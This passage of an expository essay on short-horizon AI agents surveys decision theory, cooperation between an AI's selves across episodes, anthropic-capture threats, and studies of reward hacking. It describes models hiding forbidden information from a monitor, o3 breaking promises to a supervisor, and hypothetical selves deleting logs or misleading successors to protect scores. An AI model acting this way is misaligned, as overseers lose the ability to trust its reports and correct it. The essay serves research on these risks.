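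The comment does not explain how this would happen, but indifference could make it possible. Suppose a system gives each unit of reward in the current episode a weight of 1, and each unit of some lasting good a weight of 0.001. The lasting good will rarely affect choices that change the current reward. But it will decide choices that affect only later episodes, because the system has no competing preference about them. If the system can influence its successor's preferences without losing current reward, it will increase the weight its successor gives the lasting good. That successor will then be willing to give up some reward to increase the weight further, and after many episodes the system could have a long horizon.

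This could not happen to an agent whose preferences really end with the episode. Reasoning at length may change its beliefs and plans, but by Hibbard's argument it will not discover that replacing its objective would serve that objective better, unless someone rewards it for the change. The reply therefore holds only for an agent that gives later episodes exactly zero weight, not for one that gives them a tiny weight. Further training would not reliably reduce a tiny weight to zero, because it can discourage a system from sacrificing reward in the current episode but cannot penalise a change to the successor that leaves that reward intact.

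## Whether selves in separate episodes can cooperate

Later selves can't affect a fixed-episode self's reward, but an earlier self may already have raised or lowered it. In the button game from *Open Problems with Myopia*, a self that presses gains 1 and reduces the next episode's self's reward by 10. If every self presses, the first gets 1 and each later one gets −9, so all except the first would be better off if nobody pressed and each got 0.

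A self's reward depends on its own choice and its predecessor's:

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −9 | 1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both columns. A naive self presses because its best plan, by its own weights, starts with pressing. A sophisticated self correctly predicts that its successors will press, but their choices can't change its reward, so it presses too.

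The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each has a reason to cooperate today so that the other won't punish it tomorrow. But self 6 can't punish self 5 for pressing, because self 5's episode is over, so a self needs some other reason to refrain.

### Similar reasoning as a link between selves

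Successive selves run on the same program, or nearly the same one, so they are likely to reason alike. Whichever choice self 5 makes, self 4 probably made it too, so self 5 has probably lost 10 if it presses and lost nothing if it refrains. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that even a self that cares only about its own episode might therefore refrain, because the realistic outcomes are 0 for refraining and −9 for pressing.

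Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. An online essay, *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, quotes his explanation that if reasoning leads him to cooperate, it will lead everyone else to cooperate too, since he is no different from them as a rational thinker. He denied that this involved any mystical causation. Hofstadter (1985) wondered whether people who recognised that they were typical could escape conflicts like that between the United States and the Soviet Union.

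In the button game, each self helps a different self from the one it hopes will help it. Self 5 spares self 6, but it hopes to benefit from self 4's choice. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that superrational cooperators gain the most if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's preferences. For selves in separate episodes, that sum is the objective of a merged agent. A system could therefore act like a long-horizon agent even if no self edited its successors or cared about any episode but its own.

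The selves don't have to be very similar for the argument to work. Suppose that, whichever action self 5 takes, self 4 took the same one with probability m. Self 5 then expects 1 − 10m if it presses and −10(1 − m) if it refrains, so refraining is better when m is above 0.55. When m is 0.9, self 5 expects −8 from pressing and −1 from refraining. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its victim gets 0, cooperating is better only when m is above 0.75. The threshold is lower in the button game because a press does ten times as much harm as good.

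Refraining is the better choice only if the predecessor is over 10 percentage points more likely to have pressed when the current self presses than when it refrains. A high rate of agreement does not guarantee this. If selves 4 and 5 each press 95% of the time for unrelated reasons, they agree about 90% of the time, but self 5's choice is no evidence about self 4's. This makes similarity hard to measure. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), for example, uses the raw rate at which two language models give matching answers, but two random policies agree about 34% of the time on its decision-theory questions.

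It is also unclear what a real system would gain in place of the 10 points. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests it might be continued existence, since training would have changed a system whose predecessors had misbehaved. Another possibility is deployment, which is unlikely for any given self but could be extremely valuable to it.

### What a choice affects

Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should accept this argument. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin. The two players sit in separate rooms and know that they reason the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing.

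Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. The agent's choice doesn't cause her twin's, and defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Learning that she had cooperated would be good news about her twin, so she cooperates. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, selects the output of the agent's decision procedure that would have the best results, given that the procedure has the same output wherever it runs. It also recommends cooperating, because the twin runs the same procedure.

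A causal reasoner in the button game treats its predecessor's choice as fixed, because the predecessor has already acted. If self 5 thinks there is a probability p that self 4 pressed, it expects 1 − 10p from pressing and −10p from refraining, so pressing is better by 1 whatever p is.

The evidential and functional theories can also conflict. Suppose self 4 was an older version of the system that pressed or refrained out of habit, and self 5 has inherited some of that habit. Pressing would then be evidence that self 4 also pressed, which would be bad for self 5, so an evidential reasoner might refrain. A functional reasoner would press, because self 4 never ran the reasoning that self 5 is running. Some evidential theorists would also allow pressing, on the grounds that self 5 can notice its own inclination before choosing, and its choice then provides no further evidence about what self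 4 did.

A causal reasoner would not refrain even if it chose a whole policy in advance, as an updateless agent does. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that a causal reasoner that selects policies still defects against its twin, because one twin's policy doesn't cause the other's. It also notes that functional decision theory has a serious gap, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what depends on its decision procedure.

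The case for refraining is strongest when the selves are exact copies with identical inputs. *Can you control the past*, an online essay, describes two such deterministic programs in distant rooms, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one writes also appears on the other's board, so neither can make the boards differ. The essay concludes that each program can in a sense "control" what the other does, including in the past. One commenter objected that the word should be "correlated". Another argued that if both programs are bound to defect, "if you had cooperated" assumes a contradiction, from which anything follows.

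Philosophers haven't settled the matter. The essay cites a 2009 survey on Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure as the twins' dilemma. An agent can take only a closed box or also take a visible $1,000, and an accurate predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000. In the survey, 31% of respondents favoured taking both the box and the $1,000, and 21% favoured taking only the box, while most of the rest were undecided or unfamiliar with the problem. Hofstadter's claim that similar reasoning is enough for cooperation is also controversial, according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

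Successive selves are less alike than the programs with whiteboards, because the selves work on different tasks and the developer may have retrained the system between episodes. The low threshold in the button game allows for such differences, but not for a difference that gives a self its own reason to press the button.

### A sequence with a known beginning

The first self has such a reason. It has no predecessor, so it gets 1 by pressing and 0 by refraining, even if the other selves reason similarly. Self 2 can work out that self 1 pressed for a reason that doesn't apply to self 2, so its own choice is no evidence of what self 1 did. It presses as well. Self 3 can predict this, and so on through the sequence. If every self knows its episode number and follows the argument to the end, they all press.

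Cooperation is more likely if the selves don't know their episode numbers. Suppose there are two episodes, and each self thinks it is equally likely to be in either. If both press, a self gets 1 in the first episode or −9 in the second, so its expected payoff is −4. If both refrain, its expected payoff is 0. *Open Problems with Myopia* relies on something like this when it assumes that a self thinks it probably has predecessors.

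Seeing what the predecessor did would also stop an evidential reasoner from cooperating. Once self 5 has read in a log that self 4 refrained, its own pressing is no longer evidence that self 4 pressed, so self 5 presses and gets the extra 1. A functional reasoner might still refrain if it thought that self 4 had faced the same kind of log and run the same procedure. A developer who tells each self its episode number and shows it the log so far would therefore remove one motive for cooperation between episodes, though perhaps not for every kind of agent.

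### Not knowing which episode it is

Uncertainty about its position in the sequence can also lead a causal reasoner to refrain from pressing. In the variant where pressing reduces the reward of every self after step 1,000 by 10, a self that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step refrains to protect its own reward. This requires no similarity between selves and no concern for other episodes. In the original game, the same uncertainty would not lead a causal reasoner to refrain, because pressing never reduces the presser's own reward at any position.

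The essay gives another example, in which Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 1, mutual defection gives each −1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. The game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions, so that each gets the reward for what the other did. If their actions differ, each can therefore expect 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. If Bob cooperates, Alice can expect 1 from cooperating and 0.5 from defecting. If he defects, she can expect 0.5 from cooperating and −1 from defecting. She should therefore cooperate whatever Bob does, even though she cares only about herself.

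Something similar could happen by accident in the original button game. If the training system credited each reward to the wrong one of two neighbouring episodes half the time, pressing would bring the present self an average reward of −4.5 (half of 1 plus half of −10). It would then refrain from pressing, and its developers might conclude that it cared about the future.

An agent may also be uncertain whether it is in a simulation. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes "anthropic capture", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One AI system threatens to simulate millions of copies of another in that system's present situation and to punish the copies that disobey. The second system then can't be sure it isn't one of the copies. The threat could work on a fixed-episode self because the punishment would come within the simulated episode.

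If the self gains 1 by disobeying and loses L if punished, it obeys when it thinks its chance of being a copy is above 1/L. For a loss of 1,000, a chance of just over 0.1% is enough. Limiting rewards to a fixed range, as in BoMAI, weakens such threats. If the self gains 0.1 by disobeying and can lose at most 1, it obeys only if it thinks its chance of being a copy is above 10%.

The threat also fails if the self cares only about reward in the real world. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) makes this point about a similar story in which someone threatens to torture simulated copies of a villain. An agent that cares only about real-world reward could still have a reason to cooperate if another player watches the simulation and responds to it in the real world. That reason would be causal, because the agent's simulated actions affect the other player's real ones, whereas superrationality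 relies on a link that doesn't pass through observation.

One remedy would be to build an agent that always thinks it knows where it is. But a commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* pointed out that such an agent could be certain it is in a simulation. The agent would need the much more specific belief that it is in an original world, where no other intelligence arranged for its creators to exist. The commenter doubted that developers can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

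### Paying one's predecessor

Another variant has two buttons. "Stop" gives the present self 1 and ends the sequence. "Deference" lowers the present self's payoff by 1 and gives its predecessor 10. A self facing this choice already exists, so it seems to have no reason to benefit its predecessor.

According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, the successor might defer anyway if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. Philosophers discuss a similar problem called counterfactual mugging, in which someone asks for money and the only reason to pay is how they would have treated the payer in circumstances that didn't arise. The essay adds that the predecessor may not need a simulation if it can predict its successor's behavior by reasoning.

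This route makes stronger assumptions than the others. The predecessor must be able to predict its successor and prevent it from existing, and the successor must value existing at more than the 2 points it gives up by deferring. A self that cares only about the reward it receives might not value existing at all, since a self that never exists loses nothing by its own standards.

However, selves in this game can also cooperate without any simulation or similar reasoning, because the rules let reward flow back to an episode that has already ended. A self that defers lets the sequence continue, so its successor can give it 10 by deferring too. If it expects the successor to do so, deferring brings −1 + 10 = 9, while stopping brings 1. In an endless sequence, everyone deferring is therefore an equilibrium among ordinary sophisticated selves, as is everyone stopping. A known last episode would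 rule out deferring, because the last self would stop, the one before it would foresee this and stop too, and so on back to the start.

### An agent that refuses every deal

The essay suggests giving a myopic agent a "dumb decision theory" that makes it refuse all such arrangements. The table lists the requirements and whether, according to the essay, causal decision theory meets them.

| Requirement | Causal decision theory |
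|---|---|
| Defect against copies of itself and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Meets it |
| Try to cheat on deals based on similar reasoning, and be unable to commit itself in advance | Meets it |
| Never reason from uncertainty about who or where it is | May meet it |
| Never accept a counterfactual mugging | Meets it |
| Never turn itself into an agent that accepts these deals, or build one | Fails |

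*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on AI systems that only make predictions, likewise treats the decision theory and the horizon as separate design choices. The horizon determines which rewards the self counts, and the decision theory determines which facts it treats as depending on its choice. A developer who made an AI care only about its own episode would still have to choose its decision theory.

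Commenters disagreed about whether this is a sensible way to make an AI safe. One felt "a sense of doom" about controlling ever more capable systems by keeping them dumb in selected ways. Another replied that such an agent need not be dumb by its own standards, since it might think that agents that cooperated with their copies were giving up reward for nothing. The exchange also included the view that building such an agent would be about as hard as aligning it.

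A later commenter thought that current training methods already push reward-seeking systems towards refusing these deals. Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, strengthen actions that earn more than the alternatives. Suppose a system presses with probability q in every episode. Whatever happened in the previous episode, pressing earns 1 more than refraining, so the method strengthens pressing. But the average reward after the first episode is q − 10q = −9q, so a process that selected the best whole policy would favour a system that never pressed. The commenter therefore expected more collusion from methods that select among whole policies, such as population-based training, which trains many versions of a system and keeps the most successful.

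### Self-modification by a causal reasoner

Causal decision theory fails the last requirement because of when it recommends cooperating. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows this with an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The agent can edit itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, each copy can edit itself at time 3, and they play at time 4. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

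At time 1, an edit that makes the agent cooperate will pass to the copy, so causal decision theory recommends making it: both will then cooperate, raising the agent's reward from 1 to 2. At time 3, an edit affects only one of the copies, so causal decision theory recommends making no edit and defecting. The agent's preferences stay the same, but its best plan changes because its choice has different effects at the two times. This inconsistency would not show up in a discount matrix.

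Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent would modify itself to cooperate in dilemmas that begin after the edit, but not in those that began before it. If a blackmailer had already stolen the agent's original code and was using it to predict the agent's response, the agent would see no benefit in editing itself to refuse. The agent might even pay to avoid the edit, because it reasons that nothing it does now can affect the blackmailer's prediction. They say evidential decision theory is unstable for similar reasons.

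A fixed-episode agent has less reason to make such edits than *Open Problems with Myopia* implies. In the button game, self 5 could edit the program so that self 6 and all later selves refrained, but this would help only selves from episode 7 onwards, not self 5. Self 5 also has no motive to edit itself to refrain, because self 4 has already acted. Causal decision theory therefore gives a fixed-episode self a reason to change only if it expects to face copies or predictors within its own episode.

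Selves in separate episodes could easily come to cooperate. A system might split a programming task among ten copies of itself and do better if they all cooperated. It would then have a reason to edit itself to make them cooperate before creating them, and no reason to reverse the edit when the episode ended. If the edit was as simple as "cooperate with anything that runs on your program", later selves might apply it to each other across episodes. A developer who relied on causal decision theory to keep these selves from cooperating would have to prevent such edits from carrying over from one episode to the next.

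### Reward settled after the episode

The selves in the button game are independent because each one's reward is final when its episode ends. A developer may have good reasons to allow rewards to be revised later. Suppose a system's work earns a high score, and a month later the developer discovers that it cheated. An obvious response is to lower the score and retrain the system on the corrected one. But if the system cares about the corrected score, it has a stake in everything that could affect the correction.

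Suppose self 4 earns a reward of 1 by writing a program that passes its tests through a shortcut. Self 6 works on the same program and can earn an extra 0.2 by reporting the shortcut. If rewards are final, self 4 doesn't care what self 6 reports. But if the developer would respond to the report by reducing self 4's reward to 0, self 4 would give up any amount of reward less than 1 to prevent it. It might delete logs, restrict self 6's access or leave it misleading notes. These are forms of self-binding, and self 4 has the same kind of motive for them as a moving-horizon agent.

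Revisable rewards could also make cooperation between episodes possible. If self 8 will conceal self 6's shortcuts only when self 6 has concealed self 4's, then self 6 does better to give up 0.2 and keep its reward of 1. Self 8 is in the same position with respect to self 10. This pattern could last among sophisticated causal reasoners, as long as they can see what earlier selves did and no self knows that it is near the end. Because rewards can be revised, a later self can threaten to punish an earlier one, which was not possible in the button game. Records of earlier episodes make this kind of cooperation easier, although they make cooperation through similar reasoning harder.

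An earlier self can also have a stake in what a later self does because someone predicts it, even if later events can't change the earlier self's reward. Suppose an overseer gives self 4 an extra 2 whenever the overseer predicts that self 5 won't press the button. Self 4 would give up as much as 2 of its reward to disable self 5's button, provided the overseer could see that it had done so. Self 5 would lose the 1 it could have gained by pressing, so the two selves would be in conflict.

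Whether a system would respond to later revisions depends on what it takes its reward to be. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "reward-on-the-episode seekers" for systems that value doing well in the reward process for its own sake, and stresses that the limit to the episode is important. It also notes that such systems could care about different parts of the process, such as a sensor's readings, a human's evaluation or a number in a database. A system that wants the evaluator's approval at the end of the episode gains nothing from a later correction, but one that wants a high number in the database would care about anyone who might ever change that number.

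### Incentives from further away

People other than the developer could try to exploit such a system. Anyone who might later control the database, including another AI system, could promise to raise the scores of systems that help them now. The simulation threat is similar, but relies on the system's uncertainty about where it is. *Safety Cases* considers arguments that an AI will behave well because good behaviour is in its interest, and rates their maximum strength as weak to moderate, partly because anthropic capture could undermine them.

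Developers could make promises too. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* proposes offering AI systems help with harmless things they want, including in the long term. A commenter worried that no company can guarantee such promises, since it may later lack the power to keep them, and that breaking them could damage trust in human promises generally. A fixed-episode system would give a long-term promise no weight unless the promise changed its reward in the current episode.

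Distant incentives are probably weak compared with ordinary ones. A system has to multiply the promised reward by the probability that someone will be able to deliver it, will know what the system did and will keep the promise. If the system can gain 1 immediately and thinks there is a 2% chance of receiving a later reward, that reward must be more than 50 to change its choice. Rival promises may also cancel out, since a developer can offer to reward the behaviour that a hostile party offers to punish. Neither effect is a reliable safeguard if rewards have no upper limit, because a large enough promise can outweigh any small probability.

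Training may do little to remove a system's sensitivity to these incentives. The commenter who expected current methods to discourage cooperation between copies made an exception for anthropic capture. A system that suspected it was in a simulation would probably respond with the behaviour that training rewards anyway. A system that took distant incentives seriously would then score the same in training as one that ignored them, and the two would behave differently only when someone offered the first a reason to act otherwise.

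## What trained systems do across time steps and episodes

Some training methods encourage an agent to help its later selves and others don't, even when the rewards are the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a game much like the button game. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot see. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises its reward at the next step by 1.

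| | Defected at previous step | Cooperated at previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Each round is a single time step rather than a whole episode, but the training rule uses a discount factor of zero, so it credits each action only with the reward from that step, much as if every step were an episode.

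### Reinforcing actions and selecting policies

The agent consists of one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. When Krueger and colleagues trained it with an ordinary policy-gradient method, it almost always learned to defect. They counted this as a pass, because they wanted an agent that ignored later steps.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and varies the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

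As in the button game, a rule that reinforces single actions favours defection, which always earns more in the current step, while a process that compares whole policies over many steps favours cooperation, which earns more on average.

This doesn't explain why cooperation also appeared when the interval was one step long and selection depended on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection exploited a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so its reward is higher. They give an example with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts defecting, it earns 0.5, and the selection step copies it over another agent. The copy then earns 0.5 too, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5 and is replaced by a copy of the other defector. If we follow the payoffs one round further, both defectors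 earn −0.5 while the cooperators still earn 0, so cooperators start to replace them.

A second experiment isolated this correlation by using Q-learning without a population. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. When the researchers started the agent from a cooperative state with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that start, it always learned to defect. A likely reason for the cooperation is that when defecting looks better, the agent defects several times in a row. The first defection earns 0.5 but the rest earn −0.5, which lowers the average for defecting.

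The correlation resembles the link between selves that reason alike, although these agents don't reason. They have no plans and no model of their later selves, so the experiment can't distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. It does show that selection can make an agent act as if its selves had merged, even though none of them agreed to merge.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to near its original level in most cases, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced faster and larger changes in users' interests.

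Researchers disagree about how far this applies to larger systems. Developers compare versions of a model, adjust the training settings and discard versions that do badly, which is a weak form of selection among whole policies. Some alignment researchers think this could favour systems that help later episodes, but developers may compare too few versions for it to have much effect. Some researchers expect selection across episodes to favour a system that plans for distant results, because a planner can adapt before it has experienced a failure, while others expect it only to preserve habits that happened to work. The agents in the dilemma could only have habits, so their cooperation doesn't show which view is right.

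### Training each step on its own reward

A developer can also use short-sighted training deliberately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, propose *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes more than one step to earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it can teach a system to use one step to prepare a cheat for the next. MONA credits each step only with its own reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what follows. A system can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

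Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards in each.

| Task | Cheat that needs several steps | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but trivial tests | Higher measured reward, worse programs | Lower measured reward, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hide the nationality in the wording of the summary | Learned the cheat | Did not learn it |
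| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Learned the cheat with a long enough horizon | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one coding problem, the ordinarily trained model wrote tests in which an empty list was always the right answer, then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. In the loan data, the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, but their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model described the same finances more negatively for one nationality than for another, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality failed to detect this. When the researchers changed the nationality on each application, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

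In the terms used for discount weights, MONA trains each step as a self that counts only its own reward. The self that writes the tests gets no reward when the next self passes them, so it gains nothing by making them easy. It has no reason to make them thorough unless the approval score rewards that, so its behaviour depends partly on what the model had learned before.

MONA is sensitive to how the approval is calculated. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the task after each summary, and the approval score depended on the copy's decision. The model then learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy. MONA also doesn't prevent a cheat that fits into one step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the answers. It may also reduce performance, because a system won't learn a good strategy that its overseer cannot understand.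 Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems.

These experiments test short-horizon training, not what a short-horizon agent would do on reflection. They show that a model doesn't learn to set up a later cheat if training never rewards the set-up. The models had no way to restrict or rewrite their later selves, and nobody asked them whether they would want to. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. A model that had acquired a long-term aim in some other way might still pursue it.

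### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

It is harder to find out what a model aims at than what its training rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that aims to do what its user intends will behave identically whenever the grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewards what the user intends. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about the grader.

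One experiment uses two copies of a model, each trained on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents say that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy uses the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties because, in earlier tests where they described only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

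To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average over 14 coding evaluations.

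Another test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Similarly, when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports a much weaker effect in another model, Kimi K2.5.

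In the promise test, the model makes a commitment and later has a reason to break it. The result shows that the later version gives a promise little weight when it expects a reward for breaking it. This is compatible with consistent preferences, and the model's preferences may never have shifted, since its beliefs about the grader were the same throughout. The test also may not measure resolute choice, because a resolute agent carries out a plan that it adopted, and this model might have intended to break its promise from the start.

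The method doesn't show how far ahead a model looks either. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it to protect some later aim. Only a model without a later aim could be a fixed-episode agent.

One could test whether a model has aims beyond the current episode by changing its beliefs about whether graders can affect those aims. A model that seeks approval only as a means to them should lose interest in graders who can't affect them. A similar experiment could vary when the model believes its score becomes final. If it gives up reward now to influence a correction to its score next month, its concern extends beyond the episode.

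### Reward for one action or for the whole episode

A reward-seeker's selves may also be smaller than episodes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay of January 2026, distinguishes systems that seek reward over an episode from systems that seek a high return on the present action. The return on an action at time t is

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. This is the quantity that basic policy-gradient training uses to decide how strongly to reinforce the action.

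If γ is 1 and developers give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, every action in the episode has the same return, so the two kinds of system behave identically. According to the essay, an action-level system also has no internal conflict if rewards arrive at several steps and γ is below 1, because the system is then using ordinary exponential discounting.

Conflict or indifference appears when training judges different actions by different standards. MONA does this by design. According to the essay, this should favour action-level systems over episode-level ones, though it might also produce a mixture of other drives. Developers can also do it by accident. For example, many training methods limit how much one update can change an action's probability, which can leave actions in the same episode with slightly different incentives.

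An action-level system could still do long tasks. According to Redwood Research, a developer could set the approval score to zero in deployment, so that each action's return again equals the reward for the whole episode. Each action's return would then depend on later actions, and the system would normally prefer the same later actions at every step. A system's effective horizon therefore depends on its beliefs about the scoring as well as its preferences.

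The essay defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode may not match a single conversation. If a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for confessing any cheating, the confession belongs to a different episode from the task. Several conversations that contribute to one reward form a single episode, so an agent that cares only about its current episode might care about work that its developer regards as separate.

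A system that chooses each action only for that action's own reward might find it harder to seize control of its reward, since a single action can rarely achieve this. It would take the early steps only if it expected to reward them later, once it had control. In theory, reinforcement learning favours agents that don't reward earlier actions in this way. Redwood Research finds this only slightly reassuring, because a system that controlled its reward would give up almost nothing by doing so, and even a weak concern for the reward of other actions might be enough.

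The essay also proposes an "honest test" for episode-level reward-seeking. The developer truthfully offers a system control over its own training in an isolated environment and checks whether the system sets its reward to the maximum. An episode-level reward-seeker should accept even if it expects the developer to retrain it afterwards, just as a myopic agent presses the button. A system with long-term aims has a reason to refuse. But a refusal is ambiguous, because a reward-seeker might also refuse if it doesn't believe the offer.

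### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Researchers also ask language models the questions that economists use to measure impatience in people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other amounts later closely followed a hyperbolic curve. In larger models, hyperbolic curves fitted the choices better and exponential curves fitted them worse. But in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including some that reason at length before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting increased.

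*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models discount future rewards three to eight times less steeply than people. In the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+kt), with t in days, k was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models. A reward 30 days away is worth 72% of its immediate value at k = 0.013 and 89% at k = 0.004. Reasoning before answering made one small model more impatient and a larger one more patient.

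They also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a model told its horizon will choose as an agent with that horizon would.

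*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more direct test for preference reversals. A model chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, then between the same rewards with both moved far into the future. Halevy's experiment showed that one round of questions can't settle whether people are time-consistent. But a model with fixed weights should give the same answer to the same prompt on any day. So if its choice changes between the two questions, it should also reverse its choice as the rewards get closer, provided that its answers reflect what it would really do.

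That is a large assumption, since the models never receive the money and were trained on a great deal of text about how people choose. In an exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model switched from the sooner reward to the later one, and its explanation described how humans tend to value rewards. It may have been imitating a familiar pattern. Even a real reversal would show only that the model's earlier and later preferences conflict, not whether the model expected the reversal beforehand or would do anything about it.

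Rios-Sialer and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether preferences in a neural network are too scattered to edit. They traced Qwen3-4B's preference between short-term and long-term options mainly to its middle and upper layers. Adding a particular pattern of activity to one of these layers multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but adding it slightly more strongly made the model's writing worse. The researchers, not the model, made this change, and it was much less exact than the rewriting Miller and Yampolskiy imagine. But it suggests that a system with access to its own internals could influence how patient its successors are without retraining them.

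### Keeping to plans

Experiments with agents that act over many steps come closer to testing resolute choice. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), a language model plays interactive puzzle games lasting 200 to 400 actions, with a separate store that holds its commitments. The measured rate of abandoning goals was 0 with the store and 1 without it, although the rate without it could be measured in only two of three runs on one game.

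This fits the earlier observation that a planner must record its plan before it can be resolute. But it doesn't show that the agent's preferences changed after it lost the store, because it might only have lost access to its plan. If the surrounding program enforces the stored plan, the agent is closer to being bound than to being resolute.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) tests the effect of writing a commitment into an agent's instructions. The agent's behaviour varied less than when the researchers inserted unrelated text of the same length, but there was no evidence that its answers became more accurate. Because the researchers supplied the commitment, the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent would make one itself, or keep it when doing so was to its disadvantage.

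Language models also make commitments they cannot carry out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a system that cannot restart itself the next day. If the system means the promise, its mistake is more basic than naive choice, because it is wrong about what its later self can do and not only about what that self will want. Alternatively, it may just be repeating a phrase people use.

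Waiting for a reward is another possible test. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the experiments in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait for two, and analyses how factors such as an assigned persona affect waiting. To identify naive choice, researchers would also need to ask the model at the start how long it expects to wait, because a model that gives up early may have planned to do so.

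### Offering a lock to a short-horizon system

There seems to be no published experiment in which a short-horizon AI system can give up reward to bind its later selves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses commitment devices for AI agents, but their purpose is to help separate parties cooperate.

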